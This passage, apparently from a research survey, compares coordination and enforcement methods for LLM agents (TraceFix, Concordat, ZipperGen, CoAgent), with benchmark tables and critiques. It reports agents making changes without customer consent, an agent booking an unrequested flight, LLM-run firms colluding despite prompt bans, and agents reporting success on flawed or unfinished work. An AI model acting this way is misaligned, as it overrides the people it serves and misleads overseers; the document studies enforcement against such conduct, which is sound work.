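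The ablation doesn't show that verification helps a weaker model more. Fifteen tasks, two protocols, three fault levels and three repetitions account for all 270 runs, which leaves no runs for a second model. Running gpt-5-nano with both kinds of protocol under each runtime could test this.

### Less work done without a deadlock

One task in the ablation shows why the deadlock rate alone can mislead. Several developers build features in parallel, a reviewer checks them, and the team merges the results in stages. This is the software task in which a developer and a testing agent could each hold a lock that the other needed. Its first protocol also had the reviewer leave after three approvals, so if a later test failed, a developer had to return for another review that nobody would provide.

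Xia and colleagues ran each version three times at each fault level with gpt-5-mini:

| Protocol | No faults | One fault | Two faults | Stuck runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed TLC's checks | 100% | 79.2% | 70.8% | 0 of 9 |
| Passed TLC's checks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 9 |

The percentages in the first row match 19 and 17 objectives out of 24 (eight objectives in each of three runs). Agents with the faulty protocol therefore seem to have missed five objectives across the three runs with one fault, and seven across the three runs with two faults.

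None of these runs counted as stuck. The agents may have stopped when the review didn't arrive, or continued without it. An ordinary program would wait indefinitely for a missing message, but a language model can do something else. A deadlock can therefore become unfinished work, which is harder to notice because every agent appears to have ended normally.

The repaired prompts may also have helped by telling agents explicitly which steps to retry after a failure, which has little to do with deadlock. TLC doesn't check whether a protocol gives good instructions for handling failed tools, but its counterexamples can lead the design model to consider tool failures. With only three runs at each fault level, the experiment can't separate the effect of these instructions from the effect of the reviewer staying until the end.

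### The cost compared with one agent

A developer can avoid coordination problems altogether by giving the whole job to a single agent. Xia and colleagues compared this with a topology-monitored team, using gpt-5-mini for both:

| | Team | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time per run | 93 seconds | about 304 seconds |
| Cost per run | about $0.19 | about $0.10 |

The team was 3.3 times as fast as the single agent but cost about twice as much, because each agent reads its own instructions and makes extra calls to coordinate. Each run cost an extra $0.09 and saved 211 seconds, which is about $1.50 per hour saved. Designing the protocol adds a one-time charge of $4.33 and takes about ten minutes. Three runs save enough time to make up for those ten minutes, but the team never becomes cheaper than the single agent.

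The cost table gives an average team size of seven agents, but in the full benchmark seven is the maximum and the average is about five. The $0.19 figure may come from the larger tasks, or the table's description may be wrong.

The comparison also omits how much of the work the single agent finished, which matters more than a difference of a few cents. Xia and colleagues write that a single agent gives up the verified protocol's formal coordination guarantees, but this is a small loss because it has no other agent to wait for or conflict with. If it completes more than 81.5% of runs in full, it would be the better choice for any job that can take five minutes instead of one and a half. A team has a clearer advantage when speed matters or when different people or organizations each need their own agent.

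### Replication and newer models

The paper won a best paper award at the 2026 ACM CAIS conference, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication. The Sensing & Reasoning Lab at Rutgers, where Xia and colleagues work, lists a code repository for the project, so other researchers should be able to attempt a replication. Students at the COSMOS Lab worked with the code in a summer project, and one ran TLC on a few small protocols, but they didn't repeat the comparison of runtimes.

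The experiment used only two small models from the GPT-5 family, so a replication with newer models would be especially useful. A stronger model might follow its program closely enough to make the topology check nearly unnecessary. It might also improvise better after a failure, in which case a rigid mediator would keep even more work from being finished. The most informative replication would add retry and undo operations to the mediator and program counters to the topology monitor. Those additions would show how much of the mediator's lower completion comes from strict enforcement and how much from Xia and colleagues' implementation.

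## Concordat: offering only the tools the protocol allows

TraceFix's topology monitor accepts any listed operation at any time, so it can't enforce the order of steps. Concordat, a Python library, enforces order by giving the model only the tools that the protocol allows on each turn. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) borrows the idea from session types, which programmers use to specify the order of messages between programs and check that each program follows it. Nobody can check a language model in advance like that, so Concordat has to enforce the order while the model runs.

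### The protocol of a refund agent

Concordat defines a protocol as *P* = (*S*, *A*, *s*₀, *F*, *δ*), where *S* is a set of states, *A* a set of actions, *s*₀ the starting state, *F* the set of final states and *δ* the transition relation. For each state and action, *δ* gives the possible next states. If there are none, the action is illegal in that state. If there are several, the next state depends on information known only at runtime, such as the tool's result.

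Developers don't write this out themselves. They write an ordinary Python class and label each method with the state in which it is legal and the state that follows. Sikaroudi's example is an agent that handles refunds:

| State | Action on offer | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| `start` | `verify_identity` | `verified` if the check succeeds, otherwise `denied` |
| `verified` | `propose_refund` | `awaiting_approval` |
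| `awaiting_approval` | `approve_refund` (a person decides) | `refunded` or `denied` |
| `refunded` or `denied` | none | – |

If a customer demands a refund immediately, the model's tool list still contains only `verify_identity`. If the model calls `propose_refund` anyway, Concordat returns an error before the method runs, and the state remains `start`. After a successful identity check, the next list contains only `propose_refund`. Concordat also turns off parallel tool calls, because a model that issued two calls at once would choose the second before the first had changed the state.

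In the first live run, withholding tools led a model to treat an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi then explained in the prompt that tools appear step by step, and made every tool result end with a list of the actions now allowed.

The protocol controls the order of calls but not their content. The table doesn't require the amount in `approve_refund` to match the amount in `propose_refund`. A developer who wants that has to write the check into the methods, although the person approving the refund sees the second amount.

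### Dead ends, human decisions and budgets

Concordat checks a protocol when the developer defines the class, before any model runs. Every state must be reachable from the start and have some path to a final state. If a developer added an `on_hold` state with no way out, for example, Concordat would reject the class and name that state.

This check shows that a path to the end exists, but not that the agent will take it. If a protocol contains a loop with an exit, a model could still repeat the loop forever. Concordat therefore gives each run a budget. The refund agent may use up to 50,000 tokens and make up to ten tool calls, and Concordat stops the run when either runs out, even if the refund is unfinished.

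People make some of the decisions. The model can request `approve_refund`, but the application passes the request to a human approver, whose answer determines the next state. The dead-end check assumes that the approver eventually answers.

An agent that hands work to another agent must split its budget. If it has 50,000 tokens and gives away 20,000, it keeps 30,000, so the two agents can't spend the same tokens. Version 0.0.3 of Concordat accepted negative amounts, so giving away −20,000 tokens would have left the first agent with 70,000, a bug that version 0.0.4 fixed.

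Concordat also stops developers from extending an agent in a way that bypasses its protocol. In Sikaroudi's example, a `FastRefundAgent` adds an `instant_refund` tool that goes straight to the `refunded` state. Concordat rejects the new class because the original reaches that state only after an identity check, a proposal and an approval.

### Customers who won't say yes

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The standard agent has this rule in its prompt and can always use every tool. The Concordat agent has the same rule plus a protocol with two states. In the *chatting* state it can only look things up, and in the *confirmed* state it can also change the database. A customer message containing "yes",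 "yep" or "yeah" moves it to *confirmed*, and any other customer message moves it back to *chatting*.

The benchmark's customers normally agree readily, so Sikaroudi told them to push back. The first time the agent asked the customer to confirm a change, the customer would say something like "just do it and stop asking". If the agent asked again, the customer would say yes, so an agent that asked again could still finish every task.

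| Model | Agent | Passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Unconfirmed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 | 26 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 | 0 |

The Haiku figures combine three runs through the tasks, excluding those that an API quota cut short. In one gpt-4.1 task, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and pushed back when asked to confirm. The standard agent made a new booking the customer had not requested, then changed the original one. The Concordat agent asked again, got a yes and made the single correct change.

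Without the added pressure, Haiku followed the rule from its prompt alone. The standard agent made every change directly after an explicit yes, and both agents passed 44 of the 50 tasks. The only borderline case came from the Concordat agent, whose gate at that stage also accepted "proceed" and "go ahead". The violation rates of 23% and 26% therefore apply to a setting where every customer resists, and a real airline's rate would depend on how often its customers resist.

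### Why the zero was certain

Concordat's gate and Sikaroudi's measure of violations use the same keyword test, so the Concordat agent was bound to score zero violations if the code worked. The standard agent's violations are better evidence. Sikaroudi read the customer messages that came before 49 of the standard agent's flagged changes and found that in 47 cases the customer had pushed back or confirmed nothing. In the other two, the customer had said "go ahead".

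A keyword is also weak evidence of consent. The gate would open for "yes, but not that one", or for a yes to a different question. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the latter, in which an agent asked whether a passenger's date of birth was still correct. The customer said yes and told it to update the name, and the agent did so without asking the customer to confirm the change. *XFlow* counts this as a violation, but Concordat's test would treat it as consent. After a yes, the Concordat agent can also use any of the tools that change the database, with any valid arguments, until the customer's next message. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use.

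XFlow is a language and runtime for multi-agent workflows that also blocks tools until the protocol allows them. Li and colleagues tested it on single agents and judged compliance against constraints extracted from the benchmark's policy text, so the test can reveal rules that the protocol's author left out. Compliance rose in all six combinations of model and type of business, but reached 100% in only three. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on telecom tasks, it rose from 63.7% to 100%, while with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B it rose only from 77.2% to 82.5%. The remaining violations may involve rules missing from the protocol, or cases where XFlow nudged the model instead of blocking the tool.

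### Counting only the tasks done properly

τ-bench mainly checks whether the database ends in the expected state, so it can reward an agent for making the right change without permission. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full reward. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found that 27–78% of τ-bench successes, depending on the model and domain, concealed a violation of procedure. Their definition is broader, since it includes false statements about policy, and they relied on a language model as the judge.

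The results don't rule out that enforcement lowers the success rate. With Haiku, the Concordat agent passed seven fewer task-runs than the standard agent. The difference isn't statistically significant, but treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval from a gain of about 1 percentage point to a loss of about 12. With gpt-4.1, Concordat was 4 points ahead, give or take 16.

But the standard agent broke the rule in some of the runs it passed. It failed only 16 Haiku task-runs, so it must have passed at least 13 of the 29 in which it broke the rule. That leaves at most 99 passes without an unconfirmed change, compared with 105 for the Concordat agent. By this stricter count, the Concordat agent did better with both models.

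The Concordat agent's losses came mostly from how it responded to being blocked. In 13 Haiku task-runs, the standard agent passed and the Concordat agent didn't. In 11 of these, the Concordat agent transferred the customer to a human after several refusals. Sikaroudi then added instructions to restate the change and keep asking. In the gpt-4.1 run that followed, the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent 11. The model and the prompt changed together, so it isn't clear how much the instructions helped.

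### Telling the model or stopping it

Concordat both restricts the model and informs it, because the model can infer what to do next from a short tool list. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) separated these effects in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* They gave a single agent a purchasing project with ten steps, some of which depended on others. A simulated user requested steps out of order, canceled one and mentioned finished ones again. An episode succeeded only if the agent carried out every eligible request exactly once and did nothing else.

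| What Qwen3-235B received | Success in 128 episodes |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 38% |
| An accurate checklist every turn | 55% |
| A direct instruction every turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refused forbidden actions | 98% |

Most of the improvement came before the gate was added. Under a second scoring method, which doesn't penalize an agent for citing an order number while declining a request, the gate's advantage over instructions was no longer statistically significant. The gate mattered more for a smaller model, which followed its instructions less often.

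A gate can also do harm if its record of the task is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues introduced about two errors per episode into the record, success fell from 98% to 41%. The gate refused correct work, and the agent could not override it.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which leaves all the tools available but checks each call against ordering rules before it runs. If a call breaks a rule, the model has to generate another. The rules can also cover arguments, for example by requiring refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. As with Concordat, the 100% applies only to the rules as written.

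### Rules that agents gain by breaking

An agent's own goal can also give it a reason to break a rule in its prompt. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with two firms, each run by a language model instructed to maximize profit. Both firms could make the same two products, but they could earn more if each made only one and left the other to its rival.

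Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs when no rule prohibited it. With a ban in the prompt, the rate was 44.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a program monitored the market and imposed fines and suspensions, the rate fell to 5.6%.

The sanctions worked by making collusion less profitable, and the program blocked a firm's moves only during a suspension. In the paper's model, sanctions deter collusion if *pS* ≥ Δ*π*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *S* the expected penalty and Δ*π* the extra profit from colluding. Fines could reach 100% of a round's profit. But the program detected collusion partly with the same measures of market concentration and specialization that the researchers used to score the outcome, so the firms may have learned to stay below its thresholds. It also sent firms notices every round advising them to diversify, and the experiment can't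 separate the effects of the advice and the fines.

A gate like Concordat's would help little here, because no firm's action is illegal on its own. Collusion and deadlock both depend on the combination of the two firms' choices.

### Two sound protocols that deadlock together

Suppose each agent in the two-file example has its own Concordat protocol:

```
Agent A:  take utils.py -> take main.py  -> edit and release both
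Agent B:  take main.py  -> take utils.py -> edit and release both
```

Each protocol has four states: holding nothing, holding the first file, holding both files, and finished. Both protocols pass the dead-end check because every state has a path to the end.

The two agents have 4 × 4 = 16 possible pairs of states. The locks rule out three pairs in which both agents would hold the same file, leaving 13. In one of these, A holds `utils.py` and B holds `main.py`. A's gate offers only "take `main.py`", and B's offers only "take `utils.py`". Both requests follow the protocol but cannot succeed, so the combined system has a dead end even though neither protocol has one on its own.

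The dead-end check misses this deadlock because each agent's path to the end depends on the other releasing a file. Putting the locks in the same order in both protocols would solve the problem, but Concordat checks each protocol separately, so somebody has to compare them to know that the orders match. TraceFix checks all the agents' programs together but doesn't enforce their order. A system that combined this joint check with Concordat's enforcement could exclude the deadlock. Sikaroudi lists a shared protocol for several agents as future work.

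*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that checks each action against one authoritative record of what each agent knows. The paper's mathematics covers a simple setting in which each agent starts with one secret and two agents share everything they know whenever one calls the other. A rule might allow agent *a* to call agent *b* only if *a* doesn't already know *b*'s secret. The gate would permit their first call and refuse a second.

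One of their theorems bounds the expected number of calls the model proposes before such a system reaches its goal. Suppose the system needs at most *ρ* steps of progress, some permitted call always makes progress, the model chooses that call with probability at least *ε*, and no other call undoes progress. Then the expected number of proposals is at most *ρ*/*ε*. With six steps to go and *ε* = 0.2, that is 30 proposals. The theorem can't show that the gate prevents deadlock, because it assumes that a useful permitted call always exists. Nasiri and colleagues report no experiments with a working gate and say they are still implementing and testing it.

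## ZipperGen: agent programs generated from one global workflow

Concordat checks each agent's protocol separately, so two protocols that are sound on their own can deadlock together. ZipperGen avoids this by starting from a single workflow for the whole team. Bollig, Függer and Nowak introduced it in April 2026. It consists of a small programming language inside Python and software that turns the workflow into a local program for each agent.

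The local programs send and receive every message. The model only does the work between messages, such as drafting a plan or judging a patch, and returns its result to the program that called it. A Concordat agent still picks its next operation from a short list, but a model in a ZipperGen workflow has no send or receive tool, so it can't send a message too early or to the wrong agent.

### The language

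A workflow combines five constructs:

- **Message:** one agent sends values to another agent, which the workflow names.
- **Action:** one agent calls a model, runs a tool or an ordinary function, or asks a person for input.
- **Sequence:** one part of the workflow follows another.
- **Conditional:** one agent, the owner, tests a condition and picks a branch.
- **Loop:** the owner tests a condition before each round and decides whether to continue.

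A model's judgment can still steer the workflow. For example, a model call might set a variable called `risky`, which the owner then tests. But the model can only choose among branches the workflow's author has written.

Suppose a planner drafts a plan, and a reviewer examines it only if the planner considers it risky. An executor carries the plan out, and an orchestrator collects the critique and the result. In ZipperGen's notation, the main part of the workflow would look like this:

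```
Planner: plan, risky = make_plan(task)
if risky @ Planner:
    Planner(plan) >> Reviewer(plan)
    Reviewer: critique = review(plan)
    Reviewer(critique) >> Orchestrator(critique)
    Orchestrator: answer = respond(critique)
    Orchestrator(answer) >> Reviewer(answer)
Planner(plan) >> Executor(plan)
Executor: result = execute(plan)
Executor(result) >> Orchestrator(result)
```

The `@ Planner` after the condition makes the planner its owner. A double arrow is a message, and the other lines are actions.

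### When the result arrives before the critique

The orchestrator has a problem that isn't obvious from the workflow. It should wait for a critique if the plan is risky and go straight to the result if it isn't, but only the planner knows which case applies. A programmer writing the orchestrator by hand might have it poll both queues and act on whichever message arrives first. That works until the executor is faster than the reviewer:

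1. The planner decides that the plan is risky and sends it to the reviewer and the executor.
2. The executor finishes first and sends its result.
3. The orchestrator finds a result and no critique, treats the plan as unreviewed, and exits.
4. The reviewer sends its critique and waits for an answer that will never come.

This resembles the fault in TraceFix's survey-paper task, where an analyst left while a researcher still needed it. ZipperGen prevents it by adding a control message, which tells another agent what the owner of a condition has decided. The orchestrator's generated program is then, in plain form:

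```
receive the decision from Planner
if the plan is risky:
    receive critique from Reviewer
    answer = respond(critique)
    send answer to Reviewer
receive result from Executor
```

If the executor's result arrives early, it stays in its own queue until the orchestrator reaches the last line. The reviewer gets a control message too, because it has steps in one branch. The executor doesn't need one, since its program is the same in both cases.

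ZipperGen calls this translation from workflow to local programs "projection". For a message, the sender's program gets a send, the receiver's gets a receive, and everyone else's gets nothing. An action appears only in the program of the agent that performs it. For a conditional or loop, the owner sends its decision to every other agent that appears inside, and each of them starts by receiving it.

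Projection preserves the order of each agent's own steps, but it doesn't make one agent wait for another unless a message connects them. In the workflow above, the executor may finish carrying out a risky plan before the reviewer has read it, even though the review comes first on the page. To make the executor wait for the review, the orchestrator should send it the plan only after answering the critique. ZipperGen would run either version without deadlock, so the workflow's author has to notice the difference.

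### Why control messages are unavoidable

A simple loop shows why even a cleverer translation would need control messages. Agent A tosses a coin. After each head, agent B writes one line and A tosses again. The first tail ends the loop. The workflow contains no message from A to B, so without a control message B can't tell whether to write another line or stop.

B has to write exactly one line for each head A tosses. But if B receives nothing, a run with no heads looks the same to B as a run with three. Anything B does in one run it might also do in the other, so its program can't be right in both. With a fair coin, the best B can do is write nothing, which is correct half the time.

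In ZipperGen, A sends B one control message per toss, so a run with *k* heads uses *k* + 1 messages. In general, a decision in a team of *n* agents needs at most *n* − 1 control messages.

The overhead is small in workflows that consist mostly of model calls. In one of ZipperGen's examples, two models assess a patient's notes separately and then exchange verdicts until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. With *k* rounds of reconsideration, the workflow sends 5 + 4*k* messages, of which *k* + 1 are for control. Three rounds take 17 messages, four of them for control, and eight model calls, which would account for nearly all the time.

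### What the theorem guarantees

ZipperGen defines what a workflow means using message sequence charts, which are diagrams with a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message. Each agent's events run from top to bottom along its line. In a valid chart, every receive has a matching send and no event depends on itself through other events. A chart is complete if every message sent has been received.

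Let *P* be a workflow and *D* the set of local programs that projection produces from it. The theorem has two parts:

1. For every run of *P*, the programs in *D* have a run that matches it once the control messages are erased.
2. Erasing the control messages from any complete run of *D* leaves a run of *P*.

The programs therefore have exactly the behavior that the author wrote. The same proof shows that they are deadlock-free. Every partial run *M* that the programs can reach is the beginning of a complete run *M*′, so if the agents haven't all finished, at least one of them can take another step.

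The proof builds up from the smallest workflows. A single message is either not sent, sent but not received, or received, and the workflow can complete from any of these states. In a conditional, an agent starts a branch only after receiving the owner's decision, so agents can't end up in different branches.

Sequence is the hard case, because agents move from the first part to the second at different times. In the example above, the executor may have finished while the reviewer is still reading. The proof relies on the fact, called the zipper lemma, that the agents can always complete the first part without disturbing whatever has already happened in the second. This holds because each agent finishes its own first-part steps before starting the second part, so any first-part steps it has left come next. The queues also keep messages in order, so messages from the two parts can't get mixed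 up.

ZipperGen's developers checked the definitions and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The proofs cover workflows of any size and queues of any length, whereas TraceFix's model checker searches one protocol at a time within set bounds. Generating the programs also takes little computation. A workflow with |*P*| constructs and *n* agents produces at most *n*|*P*| + 2(*n* − 1)|*P*| local constructs, or 1,400 for ten agents and 50 constructs.

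The Lean proof concerns the mathematical definition of projection, and the Python software is a separate program written to follow that definition. The software also has a newer feature, parallel branches, that the proof's list of constructs doesn't include. The project's website, *Global workflows for LLM agents*, shows two loops running in parallel and sharing three agents. It describes the generated coordination as deadlock-free by construction, but the proof would need a separate case to cover parallel branches.

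The theorem proves that a run can finish, but not that it will. When a partial run has reached a loop that no agent has entered, the proof completes the run by having the loop's owner decide to exit. A real owner whose condition is always true would never exit. Because the theorem assumes that every loop ends, it doesn't rule out livelock.

### What ZipperGen drops from session types

The idea of deriving each participant's part from one global description comes from programming-language research. *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types* (Honda, Yoshida and Carbone, 2008) extended session types from two participants to any number. In its main example, two buyers pool their money for a book. The first buyer asks the seller for a price, the seller quotes it to both, the first buyer offers a contribution, and the second accepts or quits.

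The designer writes this conversation as a global type, and projection gives each participant a local type that lists its sends and receives in order. Programmers then write the participants' code, and a type checker compares each program with its local type before the programs run. If the programs pass, their communication follows the global type.

But Honda and colleagues left projection undefined for some global types. A participant that takes no part in a choice must behave identically in every branch. In one of their examples, A tells B either "ok" or "quit", and C then sends D a true-or-false value after "ok" or a number after "quit". Neither C nor D learns what A chose, so projection fails and the designer has to change the protocol.

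The later paper *Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types* (Bocchi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) relaxes this condition by letting a participant behave differently in each branch if the next message it receives reveals which branch it is in. The paper's merge operator combines the branches into a single receive that accepts several labels, which must all come from the same sender. The orchestrator in the planning example doesn't meet this requirement because its first message would come from the reviewer in one branch and from the executor in the other.

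ZipperGen drops the condition and accepts any well-typed workflow, which roughly means that agents use only values they have and that messages carry the kinds of value their receivers expect. When an agent needs to know about a choice, projection adds the message, so the workflow's author can't forget to include it. ZipperGen does not separately test whether the workflow can be implemented.

ZipperGen follows the tradition of choreographic programming, which generates the participants' programs from a global one. Choreographic languages commonly use explicit labels to announce choices. In an example from *Mech* (2026), one process sends another the label PAY, REIMBURSE or SKIP, and the receiver's three possible behaviors become a single program that waits for the label. ZipperGen announces choices automatically through control messages, but it sends some that a careful designer could have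 avoided. It sends a control message before the owner's next ordinary message even when that message would have revealed the choice.

### Generated programs compared with monitors

Bocchi and colleagues designed their system for networks in which some programs can't be type-checked, perhaps because another organization wrote them. Each such program gets a trusted monitor that follows its local type, much like the monitors of van den Heuvel and colleagues. Programs that a type checker has approved can run without a monitor, and the whole network still respects the global protocol.

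Their monitors can check values as well as order. In their cash machine example, the server reports a balance *b*, and a client may withdraw *w* only if *w* > 0 and *b* − *w* ≥ 0.

A language model could run behind such a monitor, much like the agents under Concordat. The monitor would block a wrong message, but by Schneider's result it couldn't make the model send the right one. ZipperGen's generated programs can ensure the right message is sent, because once the reviewer's model returns a critique, the next line of the reviewer's program sends it. The workflow finishes if every action returns and every loop ends.

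This advantage depends on somebody controlling all the programs. ZipperGen can't generate the program for a supplier's agent running on the supplier's own servers, and the supplier may gain by departing from the workflow. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) addresses why a self-interested agent would follow a protocol. Its language adds each participant's choices, preferences and beliefs about the world, so every protocol is also a game in the mathematical sense.

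In their example, a seller knows the quality of a book and a buyer sees only the price. A naive buyer takes a high price as a sign of quality, so the seller charges a high price for any book. A buyer whose model of the seller accounts for this treats a high price as weaker evidence of quality. An agent could run such an analysis before agreeing to a protocol. Gopinathan and colleagues call the work preliminary and have not yet formally defined the language's meaning, so it doesn't offer guarantees comparable to ZipperGen's.

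### Workflows that a model writes

The theorem holds for every well-typed workflow, regardless of who wrote it. ZipperGen therefore lets a model write a new workflow during a run. The software checks the model's text, projects it and starts the local programs. If the check fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

By default, a generated workflow can only run developer-supplied actions in sequence, and the developer must explicitly permit conditionals and loops. It can't use the requesting workflow's variables or agents, and it returns a single result. It can still change files or other outside systems if a permitted action does so.

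ZipperGen's developers tried this on a small arithmetic problem. Each model had to spread the calculation of (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − *x*) over three calculator agents. With *x* = 2 the answer is −7. With *x* = 3 the expression divides by zero, and the instructions required the whole result to be 0 in that case. Each model had five runs for each value of *x*, with up to eight attempts per run.

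| Model | Accepted on first attempt | Accepted within eight | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

All 28 accepted workflows ran to the end, but six returned −10 instead of 0 because they replaced only the division with zero. GPT-4.1 never failed the check, yet it must have made this mistake in four of its five runs with *x* = 3. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a workflow does what the user asked.

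The models in this test are well behind today's, and ten runs each are too few to rank them. The test also partly answers the objection that fixed workflows leave no room to improvise, since a model can write a new plan partway through, but only where the workflow's author has called for one.

### Decisions based on old information

A deadlock-free workflow can still act on a stale message. Suppose a patch passes its tests, a developer changes it, and a committer then merges the new version based on the old test result. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, adds conditions to ZipperGen that can guard against this.

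In Bollig's example, a test runner and a security agent check a patch while a committer decides whether to merge it. The part of the committer's condition that concerns testing is:

@TestRunner.*candidate* = *candidate*

@TestRunner((*status* ≠ failed ∧ *status* ≠ pending) S *status* = passed)

The @ sign refers to the latest state of the test runner that the committer could know about from the messages it has received, directly or through other agents. The first line requires that state to be about the version now up for merging. S stands for "since", so the second line requires that the tests passed at some point and that the status has not been "failed" or "pending" since. A pass still counts after further checking, but not after a failure or the start of a new review, which sets the status to "pending".

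To evaluate the condition, each agent keeps a vector clock, which counts how many of each agent's events it has information about. Every message carries the sender's counts and the values that the workflow's conditions need. The receiver compares the counts agent by agent and copies only information newer than its own. If the committer has information about the test runner's first five events and a delayed message covers only the first three, the committer keeps what it has.

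Bollig proved that the value an agent computes this way always matches the formal meaning of the condition, and checked the core of the proof in Lean. The overhead was small for the merge condition, with each event taking 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds to process and each message carrying 1.2 kilobytes of extra data. In a separate scaling test, the extra data per message rose from 1.1 kilobytes with two agents to 17 kilobytes with 32 agents.

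The committer can still merge a bad patch if the test runner has found a failure but its message hasn't arrived, because the condition still holds. A monitor with a central log of every event would block the merge. The committer could reduce the risk by asking the test runner for its current status and waiting for the reply, but a test might still fail just after the reply is sent.

Writing these conditions also takes care. Bollig asked a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra to write two workflows from short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions passed every test, but in one run the coding agent first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history, and only the tests it had written itself exposed the error.

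### What happens inside an action

ZipperGen's description claims deadlock freedom "for the coordination layer", and most of the remaining risks lie outside that layer. A model call that never returns blocks its agent and every agent waiting for that agent's next message. The deadlock-freedom theorem still holds, because the run could finish if the call returned. ZipperGen saves messages, decisions and results in a database, so a developer can restart a crashed run from where it stopped, but a formal treatment of timeouts remains future work.

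When a tool fails, for example because an instrument won't calibrate, an agent can't have another agent repeat an earlier step unless the workflow has a branch for that. Agents finished far fewer tasks under Xia and colleagues' mediator than under their more permissive monitor. ZipperGen might reduce task completion in a similar way, but nobody has measured this. The published experiments cover arithmetic, monitor speed and the writing of conditions, not how much of a realistic job the agents complete.

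Each receive in the language covered by the proof also names its sender, so an agent can't take whichever message arrives first. TraceFix's repaired analyst, which accepted requests from four researchers in any order, therefore has no direct equivalent. A ZipperGen analyst would have to serve the researchers in the order the workflow sets, and could sit idle waiting for the first one's request while the other three wait for figures.

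Shared files are outside the theorem too, because it covers only messages. If agents A and B both edit `utils.py` inside their actions and no message orders those actions, ZipperGen runs them at the same time, and one agent can overwrite the other's work. Adding locks inside the actions could bring back the two-file deadlock, and then neither action would return.

The author can prevent both faults by having A send B a message when A finishes editing, and having B start only after receiving it. The edits are then serializable, as long as no other program touches the files. But B has to wait for A even when B is ready first, and the author has to know before the run which actions will use the same files.

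## CoAgent: routing all access to shared state through a mediator

ZipperGen can put two edits in order only if the workflow's author knows beforehand that they will touch the same file, but agents often discover what they need to change as they work. CoAgent, which Lyu and colleagues released in June 2026, handles conflicts as they arise. It is middleware, a layer of software between the agents and the systems they use, and every read and write of shared state passes through it. While TraceFix's mediator carries out a protocol, CoAgent lets agents choose their own actions and tries to make the outcome match one they could have reached by taking turns.

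Lyu and colleagues also ran simpler policies on the same middleware, including the two standard methods from databases. The agents had the same models and tools under each policy, which makes it easier to compare the policies themselves.

### Serializability and two ways to enforce it

Lyu and colleagues count a run as serializable only if the agents could have run one at a time, in some order, with every read returning the same result and every object ending in the same state.

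Trying every order soon becomes impractical, since ten agents have about 3.6 million. Database theory offers a quicker test. Draw an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever one of these holds:

- B reads a value that A wrote.
- B overwrites a value that A wrote.
- B overwrites a value that A has read.

An arrow from A to B means A has to come before B. If the arrows form no cycle, the run is serializable, and any order that respects the arrows is valid.

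Two-phase locking prevents cycles by making agents wait. An agent takes a shared lock before it reads an object and an exclusive lock before it writes one. Several agents can hold shared locks on an object at once, but while one agent holds an exclusive lock, no other agent can hold a lock of either kind on that object. In the version Lyu and colleagues describe, an agent keeps all its locks until it commits (declares its work final). Every arrow then points from an agent that commits earlier to one that commits later, so no cycle can form.

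Optimistic control uses no locks and extends Cursor's version check from one file to everything an agent has read. A program keeps a record of those reads, and the agent's writes stay in a private buffer until it tries to commit. If another agent has since changed anything on the record, the agent aborts, discarding its work and starting again. Otherwise the buffered writes take effect together.

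### A repair and a copy on the same servers

The main example in Lyu and colleagues' paper runs on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across a cluster of servers. Each service has a deployment, a record that names the software image it runs. A faulty update has left three deployments, including one called `geo`, on a bad image. Agent A has to find and repair every affected deployment. Agent B has to prepare a trial copy of `geo`, called a canary, that will later take a small share of live traffic. The canary has to use the same image as `geo`.

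Without coordination, the run went as follows:

1. A lists the deployments and finds three to repair.
2. B reads `geo`'s image, which is still the bad one.
3. B creates the canary with that image.
4. A repairs the three deployments it found.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. Nothing raised an alarm, because the canary wouldn't receive traffic until the next release. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided this. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found and repaired the canary too.

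The arrows show contradictory orderings. A has to come before B because A listed the deployments before B added one, but B has to come before A because B read `geo`'s image before A changed it. Giving each agent its own files or deployments to change, as Anthropic advises for Claude Code teams, would not have helped, because the two agents never wrote to the same object.

Lyu and colleagues' claim that a stronger model would have acted no differently seems overstated. A's final check listed the new canary, but A judged it to be outside its task. A more careful model might have looked at the canary's image.

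The same pair of tasks gave these results under each policy:

| Policy | Time | Canary's image | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
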